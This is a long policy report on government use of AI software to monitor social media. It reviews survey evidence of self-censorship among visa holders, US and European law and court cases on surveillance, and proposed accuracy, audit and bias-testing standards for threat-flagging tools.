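The AAPI Equity Alliance reports that 86% of the international students who responded to a survey by the advocacy group Stop AAPI Hate had changed or restricted their social media presence. VnExpress' *Most international students fear for visa status in the US* adds that 88% had scaled back their political engagement, and that the survey had 87 respondents at 36 institutions. That means about 75 students changed or restricted their accounts, and students who were frightened or angry may have been more likely to respond.

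The largest set of survey answers comes from a lawsuit against the State Department's and DHS's monitoring of noncitizens. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers filed it in October 2025. The UAW represents about 120,000 people in higher education, many of them foreign graduate students. The Intercept (2025) reported that 770 participants in a UAW survey had heard of the surveillance, and 61% of these said they had changed their behavior because of it. Among noncitizens, 84% said they were changing what they did online. EFF puts the share at over 30% for the communications workers.

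In EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions say that members deleted posts, gave up leadership roles and stayed away from union elections, and that some workers decided not to join. According to the complaint, citizens also went quiet because they feared making targets of noncitizen friends and relatives. EFF points out that the government has previously held visa holders responsible for what their social media contacts did, so this fear has some basis. No court has tested these claims yet, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* listed the case as ongoing in November 2026.

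The UAW survey is good evidence that the effect exists. Even if every member who didn't answer carried on as before, about 470 people said they had changed what they did. The higher share among noncitizens also fits the model of Marta's choice, since they face much worse consequences. Unlike Stoycheff's volunteers, the respondents were describing what they had already done in response to a program that applied to them or their friends.

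The survey can't show how common the effect is, because members who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond, and the 61% counts only people who had heard of the surveillance. It also doesn't measure how much less people said, since "changed their behavior" could describe a student who deleted ten years of posts or one who made an account private and kept writing. People may also have been reacting to something other than monitoring, such as Öztürk's arrest, in which software probably played little part. The unions were asking their own members about a policy the unions opposed, and members may have known which answer would help the unions' case.

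No comparable survey of US citizens who criticize ICE or data centers appears to exist.

### Do the findings survive the objections?

What people say they would do under monitoring can overstate or understate how much it deters them. Skeptics have long pointed out that people say they care about privacy and then share almost everything, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. On this view, surveys and studies using imaginary Facebook posts overstate the chill, and they may well do so, particularly when respondents have a cause to support. But Penney's results suggest that stated intentions can also understate it. Penney had 415 people rate how likely they would be to avoid each Wikipedia topic if they knew that the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly on the unlikely side, yet views of the articles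 fell. This is only a hint, because the raters were not the same people as the readers.

Others expect people to get used to surveillance, as they have to advertisers tracking them. This is a strong objection to any claim that Snowden's revelations permanently changed what people read. It is weaker for visa holders, because the revelations were mostly a single shock, while officials kept announcing new rules for visa holders through 2025 and each arrest or revocation reminded them of the surveillance.

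Some people respond to pressure by speaking up. Streever sued, and Gonyea refused to sign the agents' notice and told reporters about it. Forrest's model suggests that such people matter a great deal, because a population's early willingness to speak out strongly affects how long an authority needs to suppress all dissent. However, defiance is much easier to see than silence, because nobody can list the people who read about Gonyea and deleted a post.

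The best objection is that private threats silence people too. Billy Counterman's messages frightened Coles Whalen into canceling some of her performances. A council member who hears about the shots fired into a colleague's home in Indianapolis may stop talking about data centers or decide not to run again, and an activist who receives death threats may close her account. If monitoring stops people who make such threats, it could increase the total amount of speech. None of the studies above measured this benefit, so they don't show whether monitoring reduces speech on balance. But the benefit comes only from finding threats. Counting negative references to ICE, or treating complaints about utility bills as a warning sign, would discourage more speech without protecting anybody.

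The best-supported claim is that when people learn the government may be watching, a small share avoid sensitive subjects, and that share is larger among people with more to lose. The evidence does not show that monitoring silences most people or that the effect is permanent. It also can't show whether people fear software more than they fear a human reader.

### An estimate of silenced speech

A small share of a large population can still be a lot of people. The estimate below uses only assumed numbers to compare the speech lost across one state with the harm to people its police wrongly flag.

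Say that a million people in the state post about politics at least once a month, and that news of monitoring leads 2% of them to write one post fewer each month. This is lower than the 3.3 points in Kazakhstan or the 5% fall in Google searches, though both of those measured something other than posting. Each missing post would have had 50 readers, who would have valued it at five cents apiece, or $2.50 in all. The yearly loss is

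1,000,000 × 0.02 × 12 × $2.50 = $600,000

In the same year, police wrongly write up 200 people, and the worry and lasting records do $500 of harm to each. They also send detectives to the homes of 20 others, which does $10,000 of harm to each. That comes to $100,000 plus $200,000, or $300,000, half the loss from silence. The harm from these police errors would equal the loss from silence if 1% of people held back instead of 2%.

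The result is easy to reverse. If only one person in five had heard of the monitoring, and 2% of those held back, the lost speech would be worth $120,000, well below the harm to the people flagged. If detectives visited 200 people instead of 20, the harm to the people flagged would rise to $2.1 million. If the monitoring stopped enough private threats that 5,000 frightened people each wrote one more post a month, it would restore $150,000 worth of speech. Some of the missing posts would also have been abusive, and people are better off not reading those.

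Some people will reject the method. A woman who loses her job after detectives visit her could fairly say that no number of unread posts equals the harm done to her. For an agency, though, the two harms are connected, because most people learn about monitoring from reports of what it did to someone. For example, the agents' visit to the polling place in Syracuse became national news.

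## What do laws and courts require now?

No American law sets a maximum error rate for software that monitors speech. Most of the rules that apply concern the files an agency keeps afterward, and each covers only some agencies or some kinds of record. Anyone who sues an agency for breaking a rule must show some harm, which is hard for people who, like Marta, only suspect that the government reads their posts.

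### Intelligence files and tips

If the fusion center wants to keep a file on Dana, the rule that fits best is 28 CFR Part 23, a Justice Department regulation on criminal intelligence systems. Its text dates from 1993 and was still in force in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies*. The full text, in NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*, lets a system hold intelligence on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime. Officials may not record anyone's political, religious or social views unless the information relates directly to criminal conduct and they reasonably suspect the person of it. They must review each entry within five years, destroy anything misleading or obsolete, and tell the agencies that received an entry about any correction.

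This rule would protect Dana well if officials applied it to her. Reasonable suspicion requires facts that give a trained officer a basis to believe there is a "reasonable possibility" of a definable crime. The regulation doesn't set a numerical threshold, but a software flag with a 1.8% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, would hardly qualify by itself.

The regulation binds only systems that receive money under a 1968 crime control law, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *A Guide to Criminal Intelligence Policies* (2015) explains. Fusion centers draw heavily on homeland security grants instead. Many have adopted the regulation as their own policy, but a policy is easier to change than a regulation. The attorney general can also waive any requirement for a particular system, on a clear and convincing showing that the waiver would help intelligence work without violating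 anyone's rights.

The rule doesn't cover tips because it applies only to information that somebody has already evaluated and tied to a suspect. Federal guidelines let agencies share a suspicious activity report if the behavior it describes is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime, a lower standard than reasonable suspicion. Five men challenged those guidelines in *Gill v. Department of Justice*. Police had written a report on one of them, Wiley Gill, a convert to Islam, partly because he seemed to have a flight simulator game on his computer. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for the government and accepted that tips serve a different purpose from intelligence files. The analyst could therefore share a report on Dana with less evidence than a file on her would require.

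### Federal records of political speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorizes it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". Agencies may exempt their law enforcement files from much of the act, including the duty to keep records accurate, but not from this limit.

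The outcome then depends on how broadly judges read the law enforcement exception. ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) investigates threats against ICE staff, so ICE could argue that even Streever's email was pertinent when it arrived. ICE would find it harder to justify keeping the email after closing the case.

Whether an agency must delete an old, mistaken threat flag can depend on where the person sues, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether agencies may keep records that are no longer pertinent. In 2004 the FBI wrote a threat assessment of the website Antiwar.com and its managing editor, Eric Garris, based partly on a mistake. Garris had told the FBI about an emailed threat to hack his own site, and an agent had recorded him as threatening to hack the FBI's. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the FBI to delete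 the memo because the bureau had not shown that it was pertinent to any continuing law enforcement activity. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had held in 1996 that an agency may keep a record that was pertinent when it was made.

The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, as Borderless Magazine's *ICE Can Access Your Social Media. Here's What To Know* (2026) points out. Marta could use it, but a student on a visa could not. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court limited damages under the act to proven financial loss, so Dana could not recover anything for being frightened by two detectives, even if she showed that a federal agency had broken the law on purpose.

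### Privacy assessments

No statute mentions social media monitoring by name. According to DHS slides, each use must fit the mission that Congress gave the agency. The main public account of an agency's monitoring is its privacy impact assessment, which the E-Government Act of 2002 requires when an agency adopts new technology to collect personal information.

DHS has written several privacy impact assessments that cover social media monitoring. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* for USCIS allows the agency's fraud officers to view and gather social media posts while they examine immigration requests. A 2019 assessment covers CBP staff who watch public posts for threats to their colleagues and buildings (*New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security*, 2019). In August 2025, ICE approved an assessment for the protective work of OPR and Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative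 arm. YAC News reports that OPR may run one-off searches on members of the public it is targeting, in addition to its daily keyword searches.

The 2025 assessment came a month before ICE hired Amivero, so ICE examined privacy before the work began. But a privacy assessment is mostly descriptive, and the law does not require an agency to test whether its flags are accurate. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, said that threats against officers could not justify wholesale collection of personal information, according to YAC News. DHS also publishes notices when it changes its record storage systems, but the Brennan Center complained that they are full of jargon and give only "the vaguest outlines" of how the department uses social media.

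Outsiders can do little about a poor privacy impact assessment. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued over the lack of one for the 2020 census, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the group could not bring the case because it had suffered no legal injury.

Agencies can collect more information by changing a form. According to the ILRC, USCIS received one-year approval on February 11, 2026, to ask people applying to change their immigration status for their social media handles and messaging accounts.

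### The memorandum on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It is the only one of these rules written for AI. An AI system counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterward the agency must monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using these systems.

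The memorandum requires agencies to test how their high-impact software performs, which could help people who are wrongly flagged. CBP's social media analysis tool counts as high-impact, but CBP began using it before finishing the tests. The memorandum also lets each agency decide what result is good enough, so a tool could pass even if only 2% of its flags were correct.

Agencies can also dispute what counts as the "principal basis" for a decision. A system can still fall in the category when a person reviews its output, but an agency can say that the analyst's judgment, not the flag, was the basis for sending agents to someone's home. The agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. Nobody can sue to enforce it, and it does not bind states or cities, so most of the fusion center's software is outside it.

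### The government's legal case

Much existing law supports officials who read public posts. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), which led to the modern Fourth Amendment privacy test, the Supreme Court said that the amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public. Under that rule, a detective may read Dana's public post without a warrant, just as a neighbor may.

Police might need a warrant to collect ten years of a person's posts by machine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, partly because many small facts together reveal a great deal about a person's life. But phones record location automatically, while people choose to publish their posts, and the Court has not extended *Carpenter* to posts.

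Agencies also have a duty to protect their employees. Threatening a federal officer is a crime, somebody has fired on an ICE office, and it would be negligent for ICE to ignore a post that named an agent's street. ICE (2022) released a list of the policies behind its online work, including a 2012 directive on the use of public information. Its investigators wrote there that federal policy "authorizes our ability to exploit" such information.

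This argument is strong for reading public posts and searching them for threats. It is weaker for counting every negative reference to ICE, since an unkind remark doesn't endanger anyone. The First Amendment also applies to public posts as well as private ones, because it limits the reasons for which officials may act against a speaker. The Justice Department's 2008 guidelines allow FBI agents to look up public information without evidence of a crime but bar them from investigating people solely for exercising First Amendment rights.

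### Who may sue

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete harm that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. Courts have dismissed many challenges to surveillance for lack of standing, before considering whether the surveillance was legal.

The leading case is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After troops helped control riots in Detroit in 1967, the Army began collecting information on civilians' political activity, much of it from news reports and from agents who attended public meetings. Arlo Tatum and other activists said that knowing about this surveillance discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that courts could not hear their claim. It found that the Army had done nothing to them beyond gathering information, and that a subjective "chill", the fear that the Army might later misuse the information,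 was not a harm that a court could address.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided in 2013 about three months before Snowden's disclosures began, made the test harder to meet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the NSA intercept foreigners' communications. They believed the agency was probably intercepting their calls to clients and sources abroad, and some had flown overseas to talk in person. The justices held, again five to four, that a future harm must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, and they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might not be happening.

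The following year, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Court accepted that a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough. People may challenge a law before anyone prosecutes them if they intend to say something it arguably forbids and face a credible threat of prosecution.

These cases limit how useful research on chilling effects is in court. Penney's figures suggest that thousands of people avoided certain Wikipedia articles, but a judge needs a plaintiff who can show a specific injury. Someone whom agents have visited can usually do that, so standing is easier for Streever to establish than it was for Tatum. Most people who have been falsely flagged don't know it, so they can't sue either.

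Plaintiffs can also get around *Laird* by claiming unequal treatment. Muslims in New Jersey sued after learning that New York's police had watched their mosques, shops and student groups because of their religion. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), a federal appeals court let the suit proceed, reasoning that unequal treatment is an injury in itself, whatever the police did with the information. Someone the government singled out for an opinion can make the same argument.

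### The unions' case

The unions suing the State Department and DHS also had to overcome *Laird*. In March 2026 the government asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York to dismiss their case. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues only that the court has no power to hear the case and leaves the legality of the monitoring for later.

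The government denied that there was a single program. The State Department issues visas, USCIS decides applications for benefits such as green cards, and ICE deports people, so it argued that a frightened union member would have to show which agency's conduct caused her fear. It relied on *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat several agencies accused of pressuring social media companies as a single defendant.

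The government also criticized the UAW's survey. Of the 471 respondents who had changed their behavior, 254 were U.S. citizens, and the government said citizens were not subject to the monitoring and could not reasonably fear immigration consequences. A judge deciding who may sue may therefore disregard those 254 people, although a researcher measuring self-censorship would count them the same as the 217 noncitizens.

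The unions had described 23 anonymous members in more detail. The government replied that 21 of them had no application pending, so any harm to them was not imminent. It added that the other two were permanent residents awaiting decisions, but that the unions had not alleged that social media checks had ever led USCIS to refuse anybody. That is a fair point about the complaint, though outsiders would find this difficult to allege because USCIS holds the records of outcomes. The agency reported completing 12,502 checks in the 2025 fiscal year.

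The government had a separate argument under immigration law. Congress requires people to raise most challenges to deportation in immigration court, after which they can appeal to a federal appeals court. It also bars lower courts from issuing many kinds of injunctions that would protect a whole group. In 2026 another appeals court relied on the first rule when it held that a district court could not hear the claims of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist whom the government was trying to deport.

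In their answer, filed by EFF (2026), the unions claim that officials injure members in four ways: by discriminating against their viewpoints, threatening them, demanding that they disclose their social media accounts and make them public, and depriving them of other people's speech that they have a right to receive. The viewpoint discrimination claim resembles the argument that succeeded in *Hassan*. The claim about receiving speech could help citizens, who can no longer read a noncitizen colleague's posts once she deletes them.

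On October 1, 2026, Hellerstein ruled that the case could go forward (EFF, 2026). At this stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' plausible allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the agencies run a single program, that AI selects the posts, or that anyone has violated the First Amendment. The unions must still support their standing with evidence. Plaintiffs can usually demand documents once a case passes this stage, and those could include the first public figures on how many accounts the software flagged and how often officers overruled it.

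### Rulings on deporting critics

Two other judges have gone further and decided whether the government may deport people for their opinions. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrests of students such as Öztürk. The case went to a nine-day trial that July, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *AAUP v. Rubio*. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (2025), Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled for the plaintiffs. He held that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian protest in order to chill such speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs.

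In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional, but he applied his order only to the parties because the Supreme Court has restricted orders that protect people who are not part of a case, as Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* reports. In the unions' case, government lawyers cite his decision to argue that a court can't forbid officials to make public statements about their policies, since the government also has a right to speak. Both sides appealed Young's decision, and the appeal was still open on October 29, 2026, the date of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply*.

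The second ruling came from California in August 2026, in a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper. The newspaper said that some international students were afraid to speak out because the government might deport them, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*. The government had tried to end the case only on the ground that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and the court had refused. Judge Noël Wise then held that deporting foreign students over their speech is unconstitutional, writing, "In the United States, freedom of speech belongs to the people" (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

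Both judges ruled on what officials did to people after finding them. Neither decision stops an agency from searching posts or addresses false positives.

### Suits over anonymous accounts

Court challenges to subpoenas for account owners' identities often end without a ruling. The Supreme Court recognized a right to speak anonymously in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and courts in many states protect that right in private lawsuits by requiring some evidence of wrongdoing before they order a company to identify an account's owner. If a company refuses to comply with an administrative subpoena, the agency has to ask a judge to enforce it. DHS has tended to withdraw its subpoenas at that point, so the judge doesn't rule and later account owners have no precedent to cite.

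Courts have ruled on grand jury subpoenas, mostly in the government's favor. Judges presume that a grand jury is acting properly, and the person objecting usually has to show otherwise without knowing what the jury is investigating. According to YAC News, DHS says its subpoenas come from investigations into threats against officers and the publication of their personal details. If so, it should be able to win some of these cases in open court.

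### Europe

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates some of this software directly. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The ban would probably not cover the flag on Dana's post, because the software scored something she wrote. The ban comes closer to covering what ICE asked for. A European police force would risk breaking the law if it used software to rate a person's "proclivity for violence" from a general profile, without facts linked to a crime.

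Under EU law, most other police tools that profile people while detecting or investigating crime count as high-risk. Their makers must check the training data for bias, allow for human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. No American rule requires makers to state accuracy this way. But the EU sets no minimum accuracy, and a vendor could report a flattering figure from a balanced test. Police must also register these systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

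The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk police systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security. An intelligence service can therefore use a tool that would be illegal for the police, though the exemption ends if police start using the tool for ordinary crime.

Britain has no equivalent AI law, but the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires police to get a senior officer's authorization for covert surveillance that is likely to reveal private information about someone. Under the government's code of practice, looking once at a public social media profile usually needs no authorization, but visiting it repeatedly or compiling information about the person may.

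The European Court of Human Rights has also limited what records British police can keep. John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no criminal record, learned that a police database on "domestic extremism" held dozens of entries about his attendance at protests. In 2019 the court ruled that keeping them violated his right to private life. It objected that the police had set no clear time limit for keeping records of his political views, and that nobody had shown he was a danger to anyone.

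## What standards should govern these systems?

No American law would stop Dana's fusion center from buying new scoring software without asking the vendor how often it is wrong. Some people who want stricter rules would forbid agencies to search for political opinions at all. Others would allow monitoring only after an officer has written down a reason for it, or only if the agency can show that its flags find real threats. DHS would prefer to make these choices itself.

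### Forbidding searches for opinions

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) asks Congress to ban the purchase or use of AI that analyzes the sentiment of whole populations' online speech by any law enforcement agency that receives federal money. The advocacy group argues that such software scans everybody and flags viewpoints rather than actions. Its examples come from both sides of politics, including one from March 2021, when the Postal Service's Internet Covert Operations Program used AI tools to track posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against 5G and lockdowns.

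Police would lose little under this ban, since a mood score measures anger rather than danger. But the ban would be easy to evade. An agency could have a language model look for "hostility toward officers" and call the result threat detection. Boston's list of Muslim religious words needed no AI. A ban would work better if it specified what an agency may not look for, whatever software it uses.

Several proposals try to restrict these systems through budgets. The Brennan Center's *Reforms to Curb DHS, ICE, CBP Overreach* (2026) would stop ICE and CBP from spending money on technology that collects information about people who protest or record officers. A letter published by Fight for the Future (2026) asks Congress to block any DHS funding bill with money for ICE or, failing that, to impose a moratorium on ICE's surveillance purchases, including tools that track social media.

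Two members of Congress have drafted bans that would protect different people. Grijalva's *Amendment to H.R. 7744* (2026) would deny money for any list of "individuals engaged in activities protected by the first amendment" in connection with immigration enforcement. It would protect both Marta and Dana, but it applies only to the money in that bill. An amendment from Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) would bar DHS from any surveillance of US citizens meant to build a database that identifies them. It would not protect Marta, who is not a citizen. It also has no exception for crime, so DHS could read it as forbidding a file on a citizen who had threatened to shoot an officer. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, where it stays unless someone calls it up. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, concluded in June that federal lawmakers'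 bills and open letters had achieved little of substance.

States can restrict their own police. A California bill would bar state and local officers from agreements with federal agencies that further the aims of NSPM-7, according to *SB 1105* (2026), a California Senate Republican Caucus staff analysis that recommends voting against the bill. Such a law could keep a fusion center's report on Dana from reaching federal investigators, but it couldn't stop them from finding her post themselves.

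Some campaigners want to close the fusion centers. Interrupting Criminalization's *This Month in Criminalization* (2026) urges readers to support local efforts such as Get the BRIC Out of Boston. In 2021 Maine's house of representatives voted to end funding for the state's center, but the state senate didn't agree. Closing the centers would lose leads like the one on the Super Bowl drone pilot, though it is hard to say how many such leads there are. One center claimed to have helped arrest a man who had threatened to shoot up a shopping mall, but the Brennan Center reports that a San Jose police spokesperson publicly contradicted the claim.

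### Requiring a reason first

In its 2024 principles for police, the Brennan Center accepts that a public post with a specific and credible threat can be enough to open an investigation, and that agents may then monitor the suspect's posts. It also accepts narrow monitoring before public events if no less intrusive method would work. The center's *Closing the Social Media Surveillance Loophole* (2026) suggests that states could turn such policies into law. The center expects reform to be harder at the federal level, where agencies have broad powers and influence in Congress.

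*Police AI Policies*, a set of ten model rules, would require each department to document whose data a system covers and whether officers need a predicate (a factual basis such as reasonable suspicion) before they search it. A department could comply by writing that no predicate is required. The rules would also bar officers from targeting a person or group for their beliefs without "a plausible basis to conclude" that they advocate conduct that threatens public safety. This protection is weak for groups, because one member's violent post could expose everyone else in a campaign to targeting.

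Earlier guidance was even vaguer. The Bureau of Justice (2013) told police not to collect people's political views without "a legitimate public safety purpose". Boston police began using Geofeedia the following year.

A good rule would set one standard for searching posts and another for looking into a person. Before searching, the analyst would write down a possible act of violence, a place and a time. Before going through someone's other posts, the analyst would need a fact about that person beyond an angry phrase. Requiring suspicion of a named person before any search would be too strict, because the police often don't know who the attacker is. Analysts could never look for a stranger who announces a shooting on a public page.

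Under this rule, the analyst could search for threats against the council before Tuesday's vote and read Dana's post, but could not scroll through months of her campaigning, because the idiom about heads would be the only fact against her. The rule would not have hampered DHS before January 6, when collectors had found people discussing weapons and sharing a map of the Capitol's entrances. Still, a real attacker's post might look just like Dana's, and an analyst who could not check the profile might close the alert.

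### Leaving it to the agencies

DHS told NPR (2026) that it does "of course monitor and investigate and refer all threats" against its officers. It has some legal support for monitoring posts. Brookings' *How to reform police monitoring of social media* quotes an appeals court that compared posting a tweet to screaming it out of a window.

Police groups tend to ask Congress for resources and flexibility. In June 2026 the Association of State Criminal Investigative Agencies (2026) and other groups, including those representing police chiefs and sheriffs, told Congress that any new privacy rules should leave police the tools they need to identify threats. Their letter was about data purchases and foreign intelligence law, but the same argument applies to social media. Mike Sena of the National Fusion Center Association, who appeared at the hearing with Mabin, praised the 14 staff sent by DHS's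 intelligence office, I&A, to help with the Super Bowl. He asked that any reform strengthen I&A's presence in the field.

Strict rules can indeed cause misses, as I&A's clearance rules seem to have done before January 6.

Agencies have had wide discretion for years, though, and have little evidence that their monitoring works. According to Just Security, DHS found before 2017 that refugee applicants' social media accounts yielded no clear links to national security concerns, even for applicants flagged by other checks as possible threats. Intelligence officials later concluded that collecting visa applicants' usernames added "no value" to screening. When two Democratic senators asked DHS how effective its past monitoring had been, Secretary Kristi Noem did not answer the question in her reply, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office's *Wyden, Markey Urge Trump's CBP to Reverse Course on Proposed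 Rule* (2026). August Pfluger, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on intelligence, also said that concerns about "mission overreach, political bias and other hurdles" had hurt I&A's reputation (Nextgov's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026)).

Agencies sometimes use the language of suspicion to describe their own discretion. ICE told Congress that it collects information on people it reasonably believes to be involved in possible violations of federal law, or to be "directly supporting" them. It also collects information to protect its officers and buildings. ICE decides what counts as supporting a possible violation, and it can collect information for protection without any violation. In a July letter published by Sen. Edward Markey's office (2026), Markey and Representative Maxwell Frost asked how people get onto and off any list of such people.

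Lawmakers have made more progress on training. New I&A employees have no standard, mandatory curriculum, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In June, the committee approved a bill to create one, according to *Magaziner Bill to Require Civil Liberties Training for DHS Intelligence Employees* (2026), from Rep. Seth Magaziner's office. The training could help collectors, who said they struggled to tell threats from hyperbole, but the agency would still need to measure whether it did. In New Jersey, the sponsors of a bill on police AI want to learn how departments use the technology before they choose restrictions, according to Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*.

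### What a performance standard would contain

The Biden administration's 2023 draft rules for federal AI required agencies to test social media monitoring tools for effectiveness and bias. Just Security argued that police and intelligence agencies should have to do the same. The Brennan Center wants DHS to judge fusion center reports by their accuracy, timeliness and relevance rather than by how many are produced. These proposals don't specify how well a tool or report must perform, so agencies would only have to report the results.

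An agency can use the cost rule to set how likely a threat must be before it takes a given action. The more the action harms an innocent person, the higher this minimum is. The minimums below use the earlier invented costs, including 1,000 units for a missed threat, and add 20 units for the harm of a file that stays inside one agency. They also assume that a home visit prevents half the harm of a real threat.

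| Action | Minimum precision | What else the agency should need |
|---|---|---|
| Read a flagged post | 0.2% | A written purpose that names violence, not an opinion |
| Open a file | 2% | A fact about the person beyond the words of the post |
| Share a report | 4% | A second reviewer, the full post attached and an expiry date |
| Visit a home | 29% | A supervisor's approval and some sign of intent or preparation |

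An agency that rejects these percentages could publish its own estimates of the harms so the public can dispute them. The last column matters because precision describes a group of cases. Even if 29% of visits find real threats, that does not reassure a woman whom detectives visit without any reason specific to her.

#### Deciding what counts as a real threat

An auditor needs to define a real threat before looking at any flags, because the definition can greatly change the share of flags that count as correct. Police and others submitted about 100,000 suspicious activity reports to a national program between 2010 and 2017. DHS said that roughly a third had a "nexus to terrorism", but the Brennan Center found that only 2.3% helped an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list.

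An audit panel could judge whether each writer seriously intended violence, using the full conversation and whatever investigators later learned. Counting attacks would not work, because successful police work prevents them. Two members should judge each case independently, without seeing the software's score or knowing what the police did, and a third should settle disagreements. The panel should report unresolved cases separately, so that they aren't counted as successes.

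#### Auditing 400 flags

Suppose an auditor draws 400 flags at random from everything the software flagged in three months, and the panel confirms 20. Precision is 20 / 400, or 5%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points, so the true precision is probably between 3% and 7%. If the center had opened files on everyone it flagged, it would pass the 2% minimum. If it had sent detectives to all of them, it would fail badly. For sharing reports, the result is unclear because the 4% minimum falls inside the range.

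Requiring the bottom of an audit's estimated range to clear the minimum would settle cases where the range straddles it, and would give agencies a reason to audit more flags. A sample of 400 flags gives a margin of about two points, whether a center has 10,000 flags or a million, provided the auditor draws them at random. A sample of 1,600 would halve the margin to about one point. The sample must include alerts that analysts closed, or the audit will measure the analysts and the software together.

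The panel should review every home visit, because there may be too few to estimate precision reliably. If detectives visited 20 homes in a year and found six real threats, precision would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

#### Checking what the software missed

To measure recall, an auditor has to sample the posts the software didn't flag, because those include every threat it missed. Threats are so rare that this sample must be huge. In the earlier example, the better software caught 90 of the day's 100 threats and left ten among nearly 100 million unflagged posts. Someone who read a million of those posts, at five seconds each, would need about eight months of full-time work and would probably find no threats. Even then, the software could have missed up to about 300 threats in the whole stream, so its recall could be as low as 23%.

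Auditors can also use methods that take less work, though the estimates are rougher. They can read posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more common. They can also start with threats police learned about in other ways. If relatives and victims reported 50 real threats from platforms the software covers, and the software had flagged 30 of them, its recall would be about 60%, give or take 14 points. People tend to report blatant threats, so recall on less obvious ones is probably lower.

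#### Limits by group and language

False positive rates are easier to measure. When threats are rare, almost every post is harmless, so an auditor can estimate the rate by dividing the number of false flags by the number of posts the software scored. Suppose a tool flags 400 of two million English posts and 200 of 200,000 Arabic posts, and 5% of the flags in each language are real threats. Its precision is the same in both languages, but its false positive rate is 0.019% in English and 0.095% in Arabic, five times as high.

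A standard could forbid any language to exceed twice the overall rate. If Arabic exceeded that limit, the agency would have to raise its threshold for Arabic or give the posts to Arabic-speaking analysts. Raising the threshold would miss more threats, so the agency should report recall for each language on a test set. Otherwise a vendor could meet the limit with software that barely works in Arabic and flags almost nothing. An agency that attributes the difference to a higher rate of real threats should have to show it with cases the panel has confirmed, not with police records.

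Dialect and race are harder to check because an agency would have to guess each writer's race, and the guesses would create another sensitive file. The agency can more safely test the software on pairs of invented posts with the same meaning in two dialects.

#### Testing on lawful speech

A test set should contain the kinds of lawful posts that software can mistake for threats, including hyperbole, satire, lyrics, news reports and quotations from people condemning a threat. Vendors should report the share of posts flagged in each category, because an overall average could hide the fact that a tool handles satire well but flags a third of song lyrics. An independent body should keep some of the posts secret and replace them regularly, so that vendors can't train their tools on them.

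The set should also test for political bias. An auditor could take 1,000 angry but harmless posts about a school board and replace "the school board" with "ICE". If the scores rise, the software is treating the target of the anger as a sign of danger. Because every post is harmless, any extra flags are mistakes that fall on ICE's critics, even if people do threaten ICE more often.

The agency should repeat these tests whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone edits the instructions, keyword list or threshold. Given the same instructions, four language models differed more than threefold in how many documents they labeled extremist, so a vendor could change the results by switching models without telling the agency. Before switching, the agency can run both versions on last month's posts and have someone read those that only one version flagged. Slang also changes, so the agency should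 repeat the tests at least once a year even if the tool stays the same.

### Can human reviewers catch the mistakes?

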